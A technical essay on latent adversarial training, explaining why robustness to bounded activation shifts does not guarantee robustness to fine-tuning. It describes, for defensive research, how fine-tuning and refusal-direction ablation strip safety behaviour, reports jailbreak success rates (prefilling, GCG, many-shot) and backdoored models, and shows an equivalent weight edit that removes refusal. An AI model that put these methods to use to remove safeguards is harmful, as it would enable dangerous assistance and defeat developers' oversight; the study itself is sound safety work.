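# Why robustness to bounded activation perturbations does not imply robustness to fine-tuning

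## Activations, weights and the two kinds of attack

Developers usually give a large language model safety training before release, so that it declines to help with harmful tasks such as making a weapon. Researchers then attack the model to test how well the training holds. Some attacks change the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Others fine-tune the model, which means training it a little more, to see whether it still declines.

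Developers can prepare a model for attacks on its activations. Latent adversarial training, for example, teaches a model to keep refusing while an attacker changes its activations within a fixed limit. Fine-tuning can remove safety behaviour very quickly. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) took a model that gave no unsafe answers to a standard set of harmful requests and trained it on 100 ordinary instructions with helpful answers. Afterwards it gave unsafe answers to 85.7% of the harmful requests. That model had not been trained to resist activation attacks, so the result doesn't show how a model with such training would respond. One might expect the training to give some protection, since fine-tuning also affects answers through the activations, but a model that withstands every change within the limit might still give way after a short training run like this.

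### From tokens to activations

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A table inside the model maps each token to a vector, meaning a list of numbers. This vector is the start of what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream: a running vector at each token position, with hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, passes the residual stream through a series of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position by itself. Both parts read the residual stream and add their results to it. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) the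 update at one position has this form:

hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + attentionₖ + MLPₖ

Here hₖ is the residual stream after block k. After the last block, another matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A refusal is a series of these picks that begins with something like "I'm sorry".

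An activation is the vector that a model computes at a given layer and token position for a given input. Weights, or parameters, are the learned numbers in the tables and matrices that the model uses to compute its activations. The weights stay the same whatever the user types, while the activations are computed afresh for each input. Suppose a toy model has a single weight of 2, and its activation is the weight times the input, so an input of 3 gives 6 and an input of 5 gives 10. Adding 1 to the activation while the model processes the first input changes that result from 6 to 7 and leaves the results for other inputs unchanged. Changing the weight to 2.5 gives 7.5 for the first input and 12.5 for the second, and changes the result for every input except 0.

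We can split the model in two after some chosen block. Let f be everything up to the split and g everything after it. For an input x, f(x) is the residual stream at the split, and the model's output is g(f(x)). The upstream weights are those in f, which produce the activations at the split. The downstream weights are those in g, which turn these activations into output. The split is exact because later blocks get information about the input only from f(x). *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a proposition that the residual stream is the only channel through which a standard transformer's components communicate across layers and positions. Attention in the later blocks reads from earlier token positions, so f(x) has to include the vectors at all positions, not just the last.

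### Gradient descent, fine-tuning and adversarial training

Training uses a loss, a number that is high when the model's output is far from the desired one. Gradient descent uses calculus to find whether to raise or lower each weight slightly to reduce the loss, then moves all the weights a small step in those directions. It repeats this process, many thousands of times for a large model.

Fine-tuning is more of the same on a finished model, usually with far less data. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write it as a search for a weight change Δθ that makes a set of desired answers as probable as possible:

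minimise over Δθ the sum of −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

In this formula, θ is the original weights, sᵢ the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model), uᵢ the user's message and aᵢ the answer the model should learn to give. The formula has no term for the earlier safety training, and it does not limit Δθ or how far the activations may move. How far they move depends on the data, the number of steps and the step size.

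Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing resources, so many people use a lighter form of fine-tuning that *LoRA* (2021) introduced. It freezes the existing weight matrices, adds the product of two thin matrices to each chosen one, and trains only the thin matrices. A square matrix with 4,096 rows holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a LoRA addition of rank 8 needs about 65,000. For GPT-3, the largest model in the paper, the method cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000. Low rank restricts the directions in which a matrix can change but not the size of the change, so a LoRA update can still move activations a long way.

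Adversarial training puts an attacker inside the training loop. With the weights fixed, an inner search looks for the disturbance δ, within some allowed size ε, that raises the loss most. Then, with δ fixed, an outer step adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well in spite of it. In symbols:

minimise over θ the maximum, over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of the loss L(θ, δ)

The two steps alternate until the attacker can no longer find perturbations that do much damage. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such defence, Vaccine. Its inner loop searches for the perturbation that most damages the safety training, and its outer loop trains the model to withstand it. The inner search is only a series of gradient steps, so it finds strong perturbations but isn't guaranteed to find the worst one.

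### Who can shift activations and who can change weights

A threat model specifies what an attacker may change, and by how much. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) uses "model tampering" for attacks that modify a model's activations or weights, rather than only choosing its input. The two kinds of tampering look quite different in the g(f(x)) notation.

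An activation attacker leaves the weights unchanged and adds a shift δ to the activations at the cut, so the model outputs g(f(x) + δ). The perturbation bound ε limits the length of the shift, usually measured by the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A defended layer is one where the developer added such shifts during training. The model has activation robustness if, with its weights fixed, it behaves well under every shift within the bound.

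A weight attacker produces a new model, g′(f′(x)), in which either half or both may differ from the original. The difference between f′(x) and f(x) on the same input is the representation drift at that layer. Fine-tuning robustness means that good behaviour persists after such training. An attacker with unlimited data and computing power could train a harmful model from scratch, so a claim of fine-tuning robustness also needs a limit. Li and colleagues note that one formal account of such defences, by Rosati and colleagues, bases its conditions on the attacker's training budget. That budget is measured in examples, steps or computing time, whereas the bound ε is a length in activation space, and neither definition provides a way to convert between them.

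The people who might mount these attacks have very different access:

| Who | Activations at run time | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| User of an ordinary chat service | Only indirectly, through the prompt | No access |
| Customer of a vendor's fine-tuning service | Only indirectly, through the prompt | Indirectly: the customer supplies data and the vendor trains |
| Holder of open weights | Any layer, any size of shift | Any weight, any training method |
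| Thief with a copy of closed weights | Any layer, any size of shift | Any weight, any training method |

Open weights are easy to get. In July 2026, for example, Thinking Machines put the full weights of its first model, Inkling, on Hugging Face, as Axios reported in *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Anyone who downloads such a model can change it however they like and run it on their own machines, where the developer can't see what they do.

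Fine-tuning services give customers less access. A customer who follows Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* uploads example conversations, can adjust a few options, and gets an endpoint for querying the tuned model, but Google keeps the weights. Tinker, Thinking Machines' service for open-weight models, lets customers control the training algorithm as well as the data, though it trains with LoRA only. OpenAI is phasing out its fine-tuning service. According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning on May 7, 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and remaining customers can start no new jobs from January 6, 2027. Models already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

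An attacker can also corrupt a model's weights without direct access to the model. Li and colleagues include attackers who slip bad samples into another party's training data and attackers who publish a doctored adapter (a small set of add-on weights, such as a LoRA update) for others to download and merge.

No attacker in the table can shift activations directly without also being able to change the weights. An attacker with that access has no particular reason to keep perturbations within ε, or to perturb activations at all if fine-tuning works better. Bounded activation attacks are therefore mostly a research tool, and a sensible one for estimating robustness to unforeseen prompts. Developers cannot try every prompt, but harmful prompts work by producing unusual activations, so a model that withstands many kinds of activation shift may also withstand prompts nobody has thought of yet.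 Che and colleagues distinguish between using tampering to measure the danger from models whose weights outsiders can change and using it to help predict how a model will handle unforeseen inputs.

### Harmful and benign fine-tuning

Some people fine-tune a model to break its safeguards. Qi and colleagues did this as a test in 2023, on Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. With 10 harmful examples, and for less than $0.20, they got GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with nearly any harmful instruction. A vendor could try to catch this by screening the uploaded data, so for their second attack they wrote 10 examples with no toxic content. These examples trained the models to put obedience to the user first, and both models then complied with almost any harmful request.

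Fine-tuning can also break safeguards by accident. When Qi and colleagues trained the same two models on Alpaca and Dolly, two common public collections of everyday instructions, safety got worse, though less than under attack. Guo and colleagues more recently found much larger effects. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had been given some extra refusal training, went from 0% to 85.7% unsafe answers after training on 100 Alpaca examples. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also fell from 66 to 52, which suggests that the training damaged its general abilities too. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, under the same treatment, lost only 3 points on MMLU and still went from 0% to 72.4% unsafe answers, so general damage is unlikely to fully explain the loss of safety.

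A few unlucky examples can't explain the loss of safety either. Guo and colleagues ranked the Alpaca data by how closely each example's gradient resembled the gradient from openly harmful training, then used only the 100 that resembled it least. The Llama model still gave unsafe answers to 54.2% of requests, compared with 83% after 100 random examples, so careful selection helped but fell well short of solving the problem. LoRA helped more with 100 examples, holding the rate to 24.5% for Llama and 0.1% for Qwen, but with 5,000 examples the rates were 58.8% and 21.2%. After a 100-example run, ten safety examples were enough to bring the rate back to 0%. Both models are small, so these percentages may not hold for the largest systems.

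The argument about activations and weights applies to both harmful and benign fine-tuning, because both minimise a loss over the weights and both can change f and g. An attacker picks data that trains the model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, whereas an ordinary customer's data trains it for some other goal and may weaken refusal as a side effect. A defence might withstand benign fine-tuning but fail against an attack, so the two need separate tests.

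### Refusal and unlearned knowledge

Refusal training changes how a model responds to harmful requests but leaves its knowledge intact. Qi and colleagues attacked models by fine-tuning them on ten examples, which cannot contain the answers to the 330 harmful instructions in their test set. Any competence the tuned models showed on those instructions must therefore have been in the weights already, and fine-tuning only had to change the models' tendency to refuse.

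Unlearning is training that aims to remove chosen knowledge from a model, so that it has nothing to disclose even if it stops refusing. Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct to remove knowledge of biology that has both peaceful and dangerous uses. They measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which guessing would score about 25%. The original model scored 70%, and the best version from each method scored between 24% and 32%. Scores that low are equally consistent with the knowledge being gone and with it remaining in the weights while the model can no longer retrieve it to answer the questions.

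Further training can help to tell these cases apart. Relearning is the return of unlearned knowledge, or of suppressed behaviour, after a little more training. If the training text contains the missing facts, a higher score may only mean that the model has learned them again. Che and colleagues therefore used several kinds of text in their fine-tuning attacks: biology papers from the set that the unlearning had targeted, biology papers from outside it, and WikiText, a general collection of Wikipedia articles. If a few steps on WikiText bring back specialised answers, the weights probably held that knowledge throughout.

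## What latent adversarial training trains for

Refusal training and unlearning can both leave an unwanted ability in the weights that an unusual prompt may still bring out. Latent adversarial training (LAT) is meant to make the ability harder to bring out. It is adversarial training with the perturbation added to the activations partway through the model.

### The objective

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, wrote down the basic objective. With the L2 norm it is:

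minimise over θ the sum over i of max L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ), where the maximum runs over all δᵢ with ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε

Here xᵢ is a training prompt, yᵢ is the answer the developer wants, and f(xᵢ) gives the activations at the defended layer. The search picks a separate shift δᵢ for each prompt. The loss L is high when the model with shifted activations gives yᵢ a low probability. The weights θ include those in both f and g, so training can change both the activations and how later blocks respond to them.

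The inner maximum has no formula, so the search approximates it with projected gradient descent. At each step, it computes how the loss would change if each entry of δ rose slightly, then moves δ a little in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If δ is now longer than ε, the search shrinks it to length ε without changing its direction. With ε = 5, for example, a δ of (3.6, 4.8), which has length 6, becomes (3, 4). After a fixed number of steps, the search stops and the outer step adjusts the weights. A new search then runs on the next batch of prompts with the updated weights.

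Casper and colleagues used untargeted attacks, which only push the model away from the good answer. Gibberish counts as a success for such an attack, since it makes the good answer just as improbable as a harmful reply does. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used targeted attacks, which push the model toward a particular bad answer. Each training example has a harmful request x, a harmless completion c (usually a refusal) and a harmful completion r. The attacker looks for the δ that minimises

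−log P(r | g(f(x) + δ)) − log(1 − P(c | g(f(x) + δ)))

The first term is small when the harmful completion is probable, and the second is small when the refusal is improbable. The model then trains on the same expression with c and r swapped, while the shift is still in place:

−log P(c | g(f(x) + δ)) − log(1 − P(r | g(f(x) + δ)))

A model could do very well on this loss by refusing everything, so Sheshadri and colleagues added a second loss on ordinary conversations, with no shift applied. For Llama 2, this second loss rewarded the helpful answers in the data. For Llama 3, it penalised the KL divergence between the new model and the original, which measures how far the new model's token probabilities have moved. The KL penalty generally worked better.

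The same scheme, slightly modified, works for unlearning. The attacker searches for a shift that makes the forbidden text probable, and the model trains to keep that text improbable despite the shift.

### Layers, positions and the size of the bound

The formula splits the network at one layer, but Sheshadri and colleagues got better results by shifting the residual stream at several layers at once. They used four roughly evenly spaced layers, which in the refusal experiments were layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 of 32. The search optimises the four shifts together, each with its own bound. A shift at layer 8 also changes the input to layer 16, where the search can add another shift, so the total disturbance at the later layers can exceed ε.

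The activation perturbations were applied only at the prompt's tokens. The attack and the model are optimized for different completions, so the prompt is the only text they share.

They chose ε by a sweep, trying several values and keeping the one that gave the best results. Nobody seems to have a better way. Casper and colleagues said that the size of a perturbation is hard to interpret or to choose on principle. More recently, *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) sets ε at 6, while *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), which uses LAT to stop models leaking information, sets it at 2. These values aren't directly comparable because activations differ in size between models and between layers, so a shift of length 2 could disturb one model more than a shift of length 6 disturbs another.

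### Results against jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Sheshadri and colleagues tested three versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct: the original, one with extra refusal training, and one with refusal training plus adversarial training. The second version was trained with the same kind of toward-and-away loss as the third, but without an attacker. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three training runs for the two retrained models.

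| Attack | Original | Refusal training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR: a second language model rewrites the request | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling: the attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt: a gradient-guided search for added tokens | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| GCG: a stronger search of the same kind | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
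| Many-shot: a prompt full of examples of compliance, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

The side effects were small. The score on MMLU fell from 63.8 to 61.3, while plain refusal training left it unchanged, and the model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests. Training took about nine times as much computation as plain refusal training, which is low for adversarial training. In the Llama 2 experiments, R2D2, another method that trains on actual attack strings, needed over 700 times as much computation as latent adversarial training.

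The results in the last column can't be attributed to LAT alone. That model also had adversarial training in embedding space, which shifts the token vectors before the first block, and no Llama 3 run separates the two. On Llama 2, a run with embedding shifts alone reduced the success rates of all six attacks to 4.3% or less, from as much as 27.7% in the original model. Adding shifts at the hidden layers lowered the average further, though it was already low.

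The percentages are rough. An automated grader built on GPT-4o judged the answers. Sheshadri and colleagues checked by hand and estimated that in some cases most of the "successes" were false positives. Another grader gave higher rates but a similar ranking of the methods. The researchers also found their own prompts that got past the Llama 3 model, including a dangerous question presented as curiosity from a history class.

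An untargeted version did about as well as the targeted one, or slightly worse, against most of the six attacks, but much worse against prefilling and GCG. Prefilling was also the most effective attack against the targeted version. This may be because prefilled text is part of the answer, where training added no shifts, but the experiments don't test this.

### From activations to unseen prompts

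The attacks in the table all use text rather than changing activations directly. The reason to expect LAT to help against them is that text affects the later blocks only through the activations it causes.

Suppose a user sends a prompt x′ that the developer didn't anticipate. If some training prompt x has activations close enough to those of x′, we can write f(x′) = f(x) + δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε. The model's output on x′ is then g(f(x′)) = g(f(x) + δ), which is one of the cases the inner search covers. So a model that refuses under every shift in the ball around f(x) will also refuse x′, however different the two prompts look as text.

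The model will also refuse a harmless prompt whose activations fall inside the ball. This is one reason to keep ε small and to include the loss on ordinary conversations.

The argument is only approximate for real jailbreaks. The activations f(x) include one vector for each token position, so f(x′) − f(x) is defined only if the two prompts have the same number of tokens, and most jailbreaks make a request longer. Using x′ also changes the activations at the answer's positions, because attention in the blocks before the cut carries information there from the prompt. Shifts on the prompt's tokens alone don't cover that change.

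In another respect, the ball is larger than it needs to be, because it contains many activations that no text can produce. Casper and colleagues describe latent attacks as a relaxation of input attacks, in which the attacker has more freedom than a real user. If the relaxed attacker fails, so must any user whose prompts keep the activations within the ball. The unreachable activations may even be useful in training. According to *Explaining the Role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training*, perturbations that leave the region where real data lie improve robustness, while those that stay inside it improve ordinary performance. In the models behind most chatbots, activations in the earlier layers vary in relatively few directions, so a perturbation there can easily leave the region.

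Sheshadri and colleagues tested more directly whether LAT covers inputs that the developer has never seen. They took five models with backdoors, meaning that a secret trigger phrase made each model help with harmful requests, and trained each to prefer harmless answers without showing it the trigger. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. On one of the five, the score with the trigger present was −6.95 before training, −1.27 after ordinary preference training and 2.78 after the same training with LAT. LAT did much better than ordinary training on all five. Casper and colleagues had earlier got more mixed results with untargeted attacks at a single layer. In one of their two text-generation experiments, embedding-space training removed backdoors better than LAT did, and under some settings LAT left them more firmly in place.

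A more ambitious argument for LAT is that models represent concepts more abstractly in their hidden layers than in their inputs, so training there might remove the mechanism behind a bad behaviour and not just block some ways of triggering it. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) also argues that robustness at this level can bring "more persistent changes" than training on inputs. If the mechanism were gone, fine-tuning would have little to restore. Sheshadri and colleagues said their results supported this hypothesis without confirming it, and in their tests LAT slowed relearning but did not stop it.

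### History of the idea

LAT grew out of a worry that a model could behave well in training but badly on some input the trainers can't construct. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) gives Paul Christiano's example of a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody had factorised. An adversary can't produce this input without factorising the number. Christiano's solution was to relax the task by letting the adversary merely describe such an input. This works only if the adversary can easily find bad descriptions and the model can feasibly behave well on all of them.

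Jermyn's *Latent Adversarial Training* (2022) replaced descriptions with edits to the activations, so the adversary no longer needs the factors of RSA-2048. It only has to find the activations that switch the model between good and bad behaviour. Without limits, though, the adversary can shift the last layer's activations toward any word, and no amount of training will help. Jermyn suggested limiting the size of the edits, restricting them to a small share of the activations, and keeping them away from the last few layers. Sheshadri and colleagues' version limits the size of the edits but not the share of activations edited, since an L2 ball allows small changes to every entry at once. Its last edit comes only two blocks before the end of the model.

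One reader of Jermyn's post objected that small edits could miss the switch. If the activation that registers the factors is normally near zero and becomes very large when they appear, a bounded edit can't push it far enough. Finding small upstream edits that add up to the same effect might be as hard as factorising the number. Someone conceded the point in a reply and suggested tying the limit on edits to the size of the model's weights. Current LAT uses a fixed ε instead.

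Casper and colleagues tested the idea on image classifiers, text classifiers and Llama-2-7b-chat. They explicitly said they were not considering an attacker with access to the activations, and they warned that a model that resists activation shifts could give people a "false sense of security".

### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, are easy to confuse with LAT because they also work on activations. They are meant to disrupt the model's computation when it starts to produce something harmful. The developer trains the model so that its activations on harmful text point in a different direction from the original model's. A second loss keeps its activations on ordinary text close to the original ones.

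Circuit-breaker training has no inner attacker, no δ and no ε. A model with circuit breakers may withstand activation attacks, but it was not trained against shifts of a given size, so there is no trained bound to compare with the movement that fine-tuning causes. Developers can combine the two approaches. RMU, one of the unlearning methods in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments, pushes activations on forbidden text toward a random vector, much as circuit breakers push them away from their old direction. Sheshadri and colleagues added LAT by running an attacker against that process, which worked best when the attacker shifted activations at the layer just before the one RMU redirects.

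### Limits of the trained guarantee

LAT trains a model for activation robustness, but a successful run doesn't prove that the model has it. The inner search takes only a few steps (16 in the *Sparse Autoencoders* implementation and 8 in *Trusted Model Environment*) through a space with thousands of dimensions per token, so it can easily miss the worst shift.

The training data are also finite. Sheshadri and colleagues generated their harmful requests with a single small model, Mistral-7B, kept those of medium length and removed some to increase variety. Training therefore covers a finite set of balls around the activations those prompts produce, and the loss does not directly constrain activations outside them.

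The shape of the ball is somewhat arbitrary as well. An L2 ball allows the same distance in every direction, but activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A shift of length ε may be well within normal variation in one direction and far outside it in another. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to correct for this when training a model to forget the Harry Potter books. They whitened the activations (rescaled them to vary equally in all directions), bounded the shift in the rescaled space, and converted it back. LAT no longer lowered the MMLU score, but the forgetting was weaker. When the prompt included a summary of the plot, the model scored 0.119 on a measure of familiarity with the books, compared with 0.039 for LAT without whitening and 0.575 before unlearning. The whitened runs also used LoRA, so the change in shape may not be the cause. Casper and colleagues tried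 a simpler rescaling, by the standard deviation of each neuron, and saw no clear difference.

An attacker who isn't confined to the perturbation bound used in training can do quite well. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-2-7b-chat, whose tendency to refuse depends heavily on a single direction in its activations. They compared the ordinary model with a version given embedding-space training and another given LAT at layer 4, following Casper and colleagues' method. For each model, they took the differences in activations within 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and separated them into directions. They had expected LAT to spread refusal across more directions, but it concentrated refusal in fewer. The two main directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in the LAT model, compared with about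 54% in the ordinary model and 49% in the one with embedding-space training.

Abbas and colleagues then removed each model's own refusal direction from its activations at every layer and position, an attack with no limit on its size. The LAT model then refused 16.9% of harmful requests, the ordinary model 20.4% and the embedding-trained model 38.1%. The gap between the first two could be chance, but LAT didn't help here. Of the three directions, the LAT model's was also the most effective to remove from the other two models. The study tested only one small model and the single-layer kind of LAT, so the targeted four-layer version might behave differently.

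The weights stay fixed during each inner search for a perturbation δ. They change between searches, so the model faces attacks at many values of θ, but all of these values arise from the developer's own training toward better behaviour. The search never includes a weight change Δθ that would bring the harmful answers back. The final training loss is evidence about g(f(x) + δ) for the finished f and g, whereas a fine-tuned model computes g′(f′(x)).

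## When a weight change counts as a bounded activation change

After some weight changes, the new model's output g′(f′(x)) equals g(f(x) + δ) for some shift δ within the bound. If the original model is robust to activation shifts within that bound, the new model is certain to behave well too.

### Small changes to the upstream weights

Suppose a model gives a good answer to x under every shift of length at most ε at each token position. Someone then changes the upstream weights and leaves the downstream weights alone, so the new model computes g(f′(x)). Call the representation drift δ* = f′(x) − f(x). Then

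g(f′(x)) = g(f(x) + δ*)

If δ* is no longer than ε at any position, it is one of the shifts that the model withstands, so the new model's answer to x is good. That is the whole proof. The later blocks do the same computation on f′(x) whether an attacker added the difference or new weights produced it. (The proof is original to this text, as are the toy calculations and the extension to several layers below.)

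Drift must be measured with the same norm as ε. If the bound applies to all positions together, a drift of ε at each of 100 positions has a total Euclidean length of 10ε, which exceeds the bound.

After a drift of length d, the model is guaranteed to withstand further shifts only up to ε − d, so several rounds of fine-tuning share the same ε. Unusual prompts also reduce the shift that remains safe. If ε is 4 and a jailbreak already puts the activations at a distance of 3 from those of a training prompt, a weight change can safely add only 1.

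### A worked example

In a toy model, the upstream part is a matrix W that maps an input x to a two-entry activation vector h = Wx, and the downstream part is a vector v. The model refuses when its refusal score, v·h − 5, is positive. If W multiplies its input by 5 and v = (1, 0), a harmful prompt x = (2, 0) gives h = (10, 0) and a refusal score of 5.

For this linear rule, the distance from h to the point where refusal ends is the score divided by the length of v. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) uses the same formula to calculate how large a shift would fool its detector for malicious instructions hidden in text. Here the distance is 5. With ε = 4, the worst allowed shift is (−4, 0), which leaves a score of 1, so the model has activation robustness on this prompt.

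| Change | h | Distance moved | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (10, 0) | 0 | 5 |
| Worst shift within ε | (6, 0) | 4 | 1 |
| First entry of W from 5 to 4 | (8, 0) | 2 | 3 |
| First entry of W from 5 to 2 | (4, 0) | 6 | −1 |
| v from (1, 0) to (0.4, 0) | (10, 0) | 0 | −1 |

The smaller change to W moves h by 2, so the proof applies and the model still refuses. The larger one moves h by 6, and the model stops refusing. The change to v also stops the refusal, but it doesn't move h, so monitoring only this layer's activations would not detect it. Ordinary prompts might not reveal it either. A benign prompt with h = (0, 10) has a score of −5 both before and after the change to v, and the model answers it as usual.

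A model can still refuse after its activations drift by more than ε. For example, changing the lower-left entry of W from 0 to 10 moves h to (10, 20), a distance of 20, but the score stays at 5. The proof gives a sufficient condition for good behaviour, so when that condition fails, testing the model is the only way to find out what it does.

### The five conditions

The proof requires that:

- the drift is no longer than ε;
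- the downstream weights stay the same;
- the original guarantee covers the input x;
- the guarantee covers every token position where the activations move;
- the guarantee is exact, with no harmful shift inside the bound.

Ordinary fine-tuning breaks the second condition. LoRA users often adapt matrices in every block. The LAT implementation in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, for example, puts adapters on all the attention and MLP matrices, adding trainable weights equal to about 2.1% of the model's parameters. An attacker's adapter with the same layout would change the weights on both sides of any defended layer. A vendor that runs fine-tuning for its customers could do better by freezing the downstream weights and rejecting any update that causes too much drift on a set of harmful prompts, but it can't impose these limits on people who hold the weights themselves.

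The condition on positions is also hard to meet. New upstream weights change activations at every position, including those of the answer, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues added shifts only at the prompt's tokens. Such training can cover at most the first token of an answer, which the model predicts from the prompt alone. Each later token also depends on activations at answer positions, which the new weights have shifted too. An updated model might therefore start with the usual first word of a refusal and then continue differently. Training with shifts at answer positions as well would remove this limitation.

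LAT doesn't give an exact guarantee either, because its search can miss the worst shift. Fine-tuning follows a gradient, so its drift isn't random, and we can't assume that it will rarely hit a harmful direction the search missed. That assumption would be reasonable for random drift. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) explain in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* that in a space with many dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to the gradient and so barely affects the loss. In their experiments on movie reviews, every kind of adversarial training beat training with random noise.

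### How a linear layer turns a weight change into a shift

For a single linear layer, h = Wx, the drift is easy to compute. If fine-tuning changes W to W + ΔW, the new activation is Wx + ΔWx, so the drift is ΔWx. Its length satisfies

‖ΔWx‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ ‖x‖

Here ‖ΔW‖ is the operator norm, the largest factor by which ΔW stretches any vector. The drift is therefore within ε whenever ‖ΔW‖ is at most ε/‖x‖. For an input with 4,096 entries, each of size 1, ‖x‖ is 64, so ε = 6 would allow an operator norm of about 0.09.

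The inequality describes the worst case, and many inputs move much less. Training examples, however, tend to get close to the worst case. Let q be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss with respect to h. The chain rule gives the gradient with respect to W as qxᵀ, a matrix built from q and x. One step of gradient descent on one example, with step size η, then gives

ΔW = −ηqxᵀ, so ΔWx = −η‖x‖²q

This drift has length exactly ‖ΔW‖ ‖x‖ and direction −q, which is also the direction in which a latent attacker with the same loss would first move δ. So when the loss rewards a harmful completion, the first fine-tuning step on an upstream matrix and the first step of a targeted latent attack move the activation in the same direction.

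A weight attacker is more restricted in one respect, because a single ΔW determines the drift on every prompt, while an activation attacker can choose a separate shift for each. After the step above, the drift on another input z is −η(x·z)q. Its size is proportional to |x·z|, and it has the same direction as the drift on x, or the opposite direction if x·z is negative. If harmful requests have similar inputs at this layer, training on one of them also shifts the activations on the others.

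Real blocks also contain nonlinear parts. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares small weight changes with small activation shifts in the kind of MLP that most current models use, which has two input matrices and one output matrix. To a first approximation, a shift to the MLP's input has the same form of effect as a change to the input matrices. A change to the output matrix adds a term that a shift at the input can't account for, but a shift at the output can. The shift has to come after the changed weights, which is also why the proof allows changes to f and not to g.

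Adila and colleagues then tested whether activation shifts could replace fine-tuning in practice. They froze the weights and trained a small module after every block, which added a shift that depended on the activation. Across six question-answering and reasoning benchmarks, this came within 1 percentage point of full fine-tuning on average. But the shifts were applied after every block with no ε limiting their size, so the result doesn't suggest that fine-tuning usually stays within the bound a model was trained to withstand. Adila and colleagues also warn that their approximation may fail for large changes.

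### Exact equivalences

Some activation changes are identical to weight changes at any size. The simplest is a steering vector, a constant vector s that someone adds to a layer's output to push the model toward some behaviour. Many layers already add a constant vector b, called a bias, after multiplying by W. Since (Wx + b) + s = Wx + (b + s), steering by s is the same as changing the bias by s. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put this case and two kinds of weight change into a common form:

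| Change at one linear layer | Drift of the layer's output on input x |
|---|---|
| Steering vector s, or a bias change of s | s, the same for every input |
| Changes ΔW and Δb to the weights and bias | ΔWx + Δb |
| LoRA update, with ΔW = BA | BAx, always a combination of the columns of B |

If the defended activation is this layer's output, a model that withstands every shift within ε also withstands every bias change within ε, on the inputs and positions the guarantee covers. A bias change causes the same drift for every input, so a developer can check its size without running the model. For the other two rows, the drift depends on x.

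Xu and colleagues also made all three kinds of change at a single layer of two models, Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, and gradually increased their strength. The models' preference for a target concept, such as power-seeking, at first rose roughly linearly and then levelled off. Their ability to write coherent, relevant text was highest near zero strength and fell as the change grew. All three kinds of change produced similar curves. This supports treating edits to one layer as shifts, but provides little evidence about fine-tuning that changes every block at once.

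The second exact equivalence involves refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each, they found a direction in the residual stream whose removal largely stopped the model from refusing. If r is a vector of length 1 in that direction, removal replaces each activation h with

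h − r(r·h)

An attacker can do this while the model runs, at every layer and position, or edit the weights once so that no part of the model writes anything along r. Arditi and colleagues proved that the two methods give the same result.

Let W be a matrix that writes to the residual stream, and let t be its input. The stream goes from h to h + Wt. Removing r from the sum gives

h + Wt − rrᵀ(h + Wt)

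Suppose h has no component along r, so rᵀh = 0. The expression then equals h + (W − rrᵀW)t, which is what the model would compute if W were replaced by W − rrᵀW. Making the same edit to the token embedding table ensures that rᵀh = 0 at the start, and the edited matrices keep it at 0 from then on, as long as any output biases are edited too.

As *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes, the two versions are mathematically identical in effect but belong to different threat models. Removing the direction at run time requires control of the software that runs the model, whereas edited weights keep the change in any software. Abbas and colleagues' LAT model refused 16.9% of harmful requests after they removed the refusal direction from its activations. The equivalent weight edit would produce the same refusal rate without any fine-tuning.

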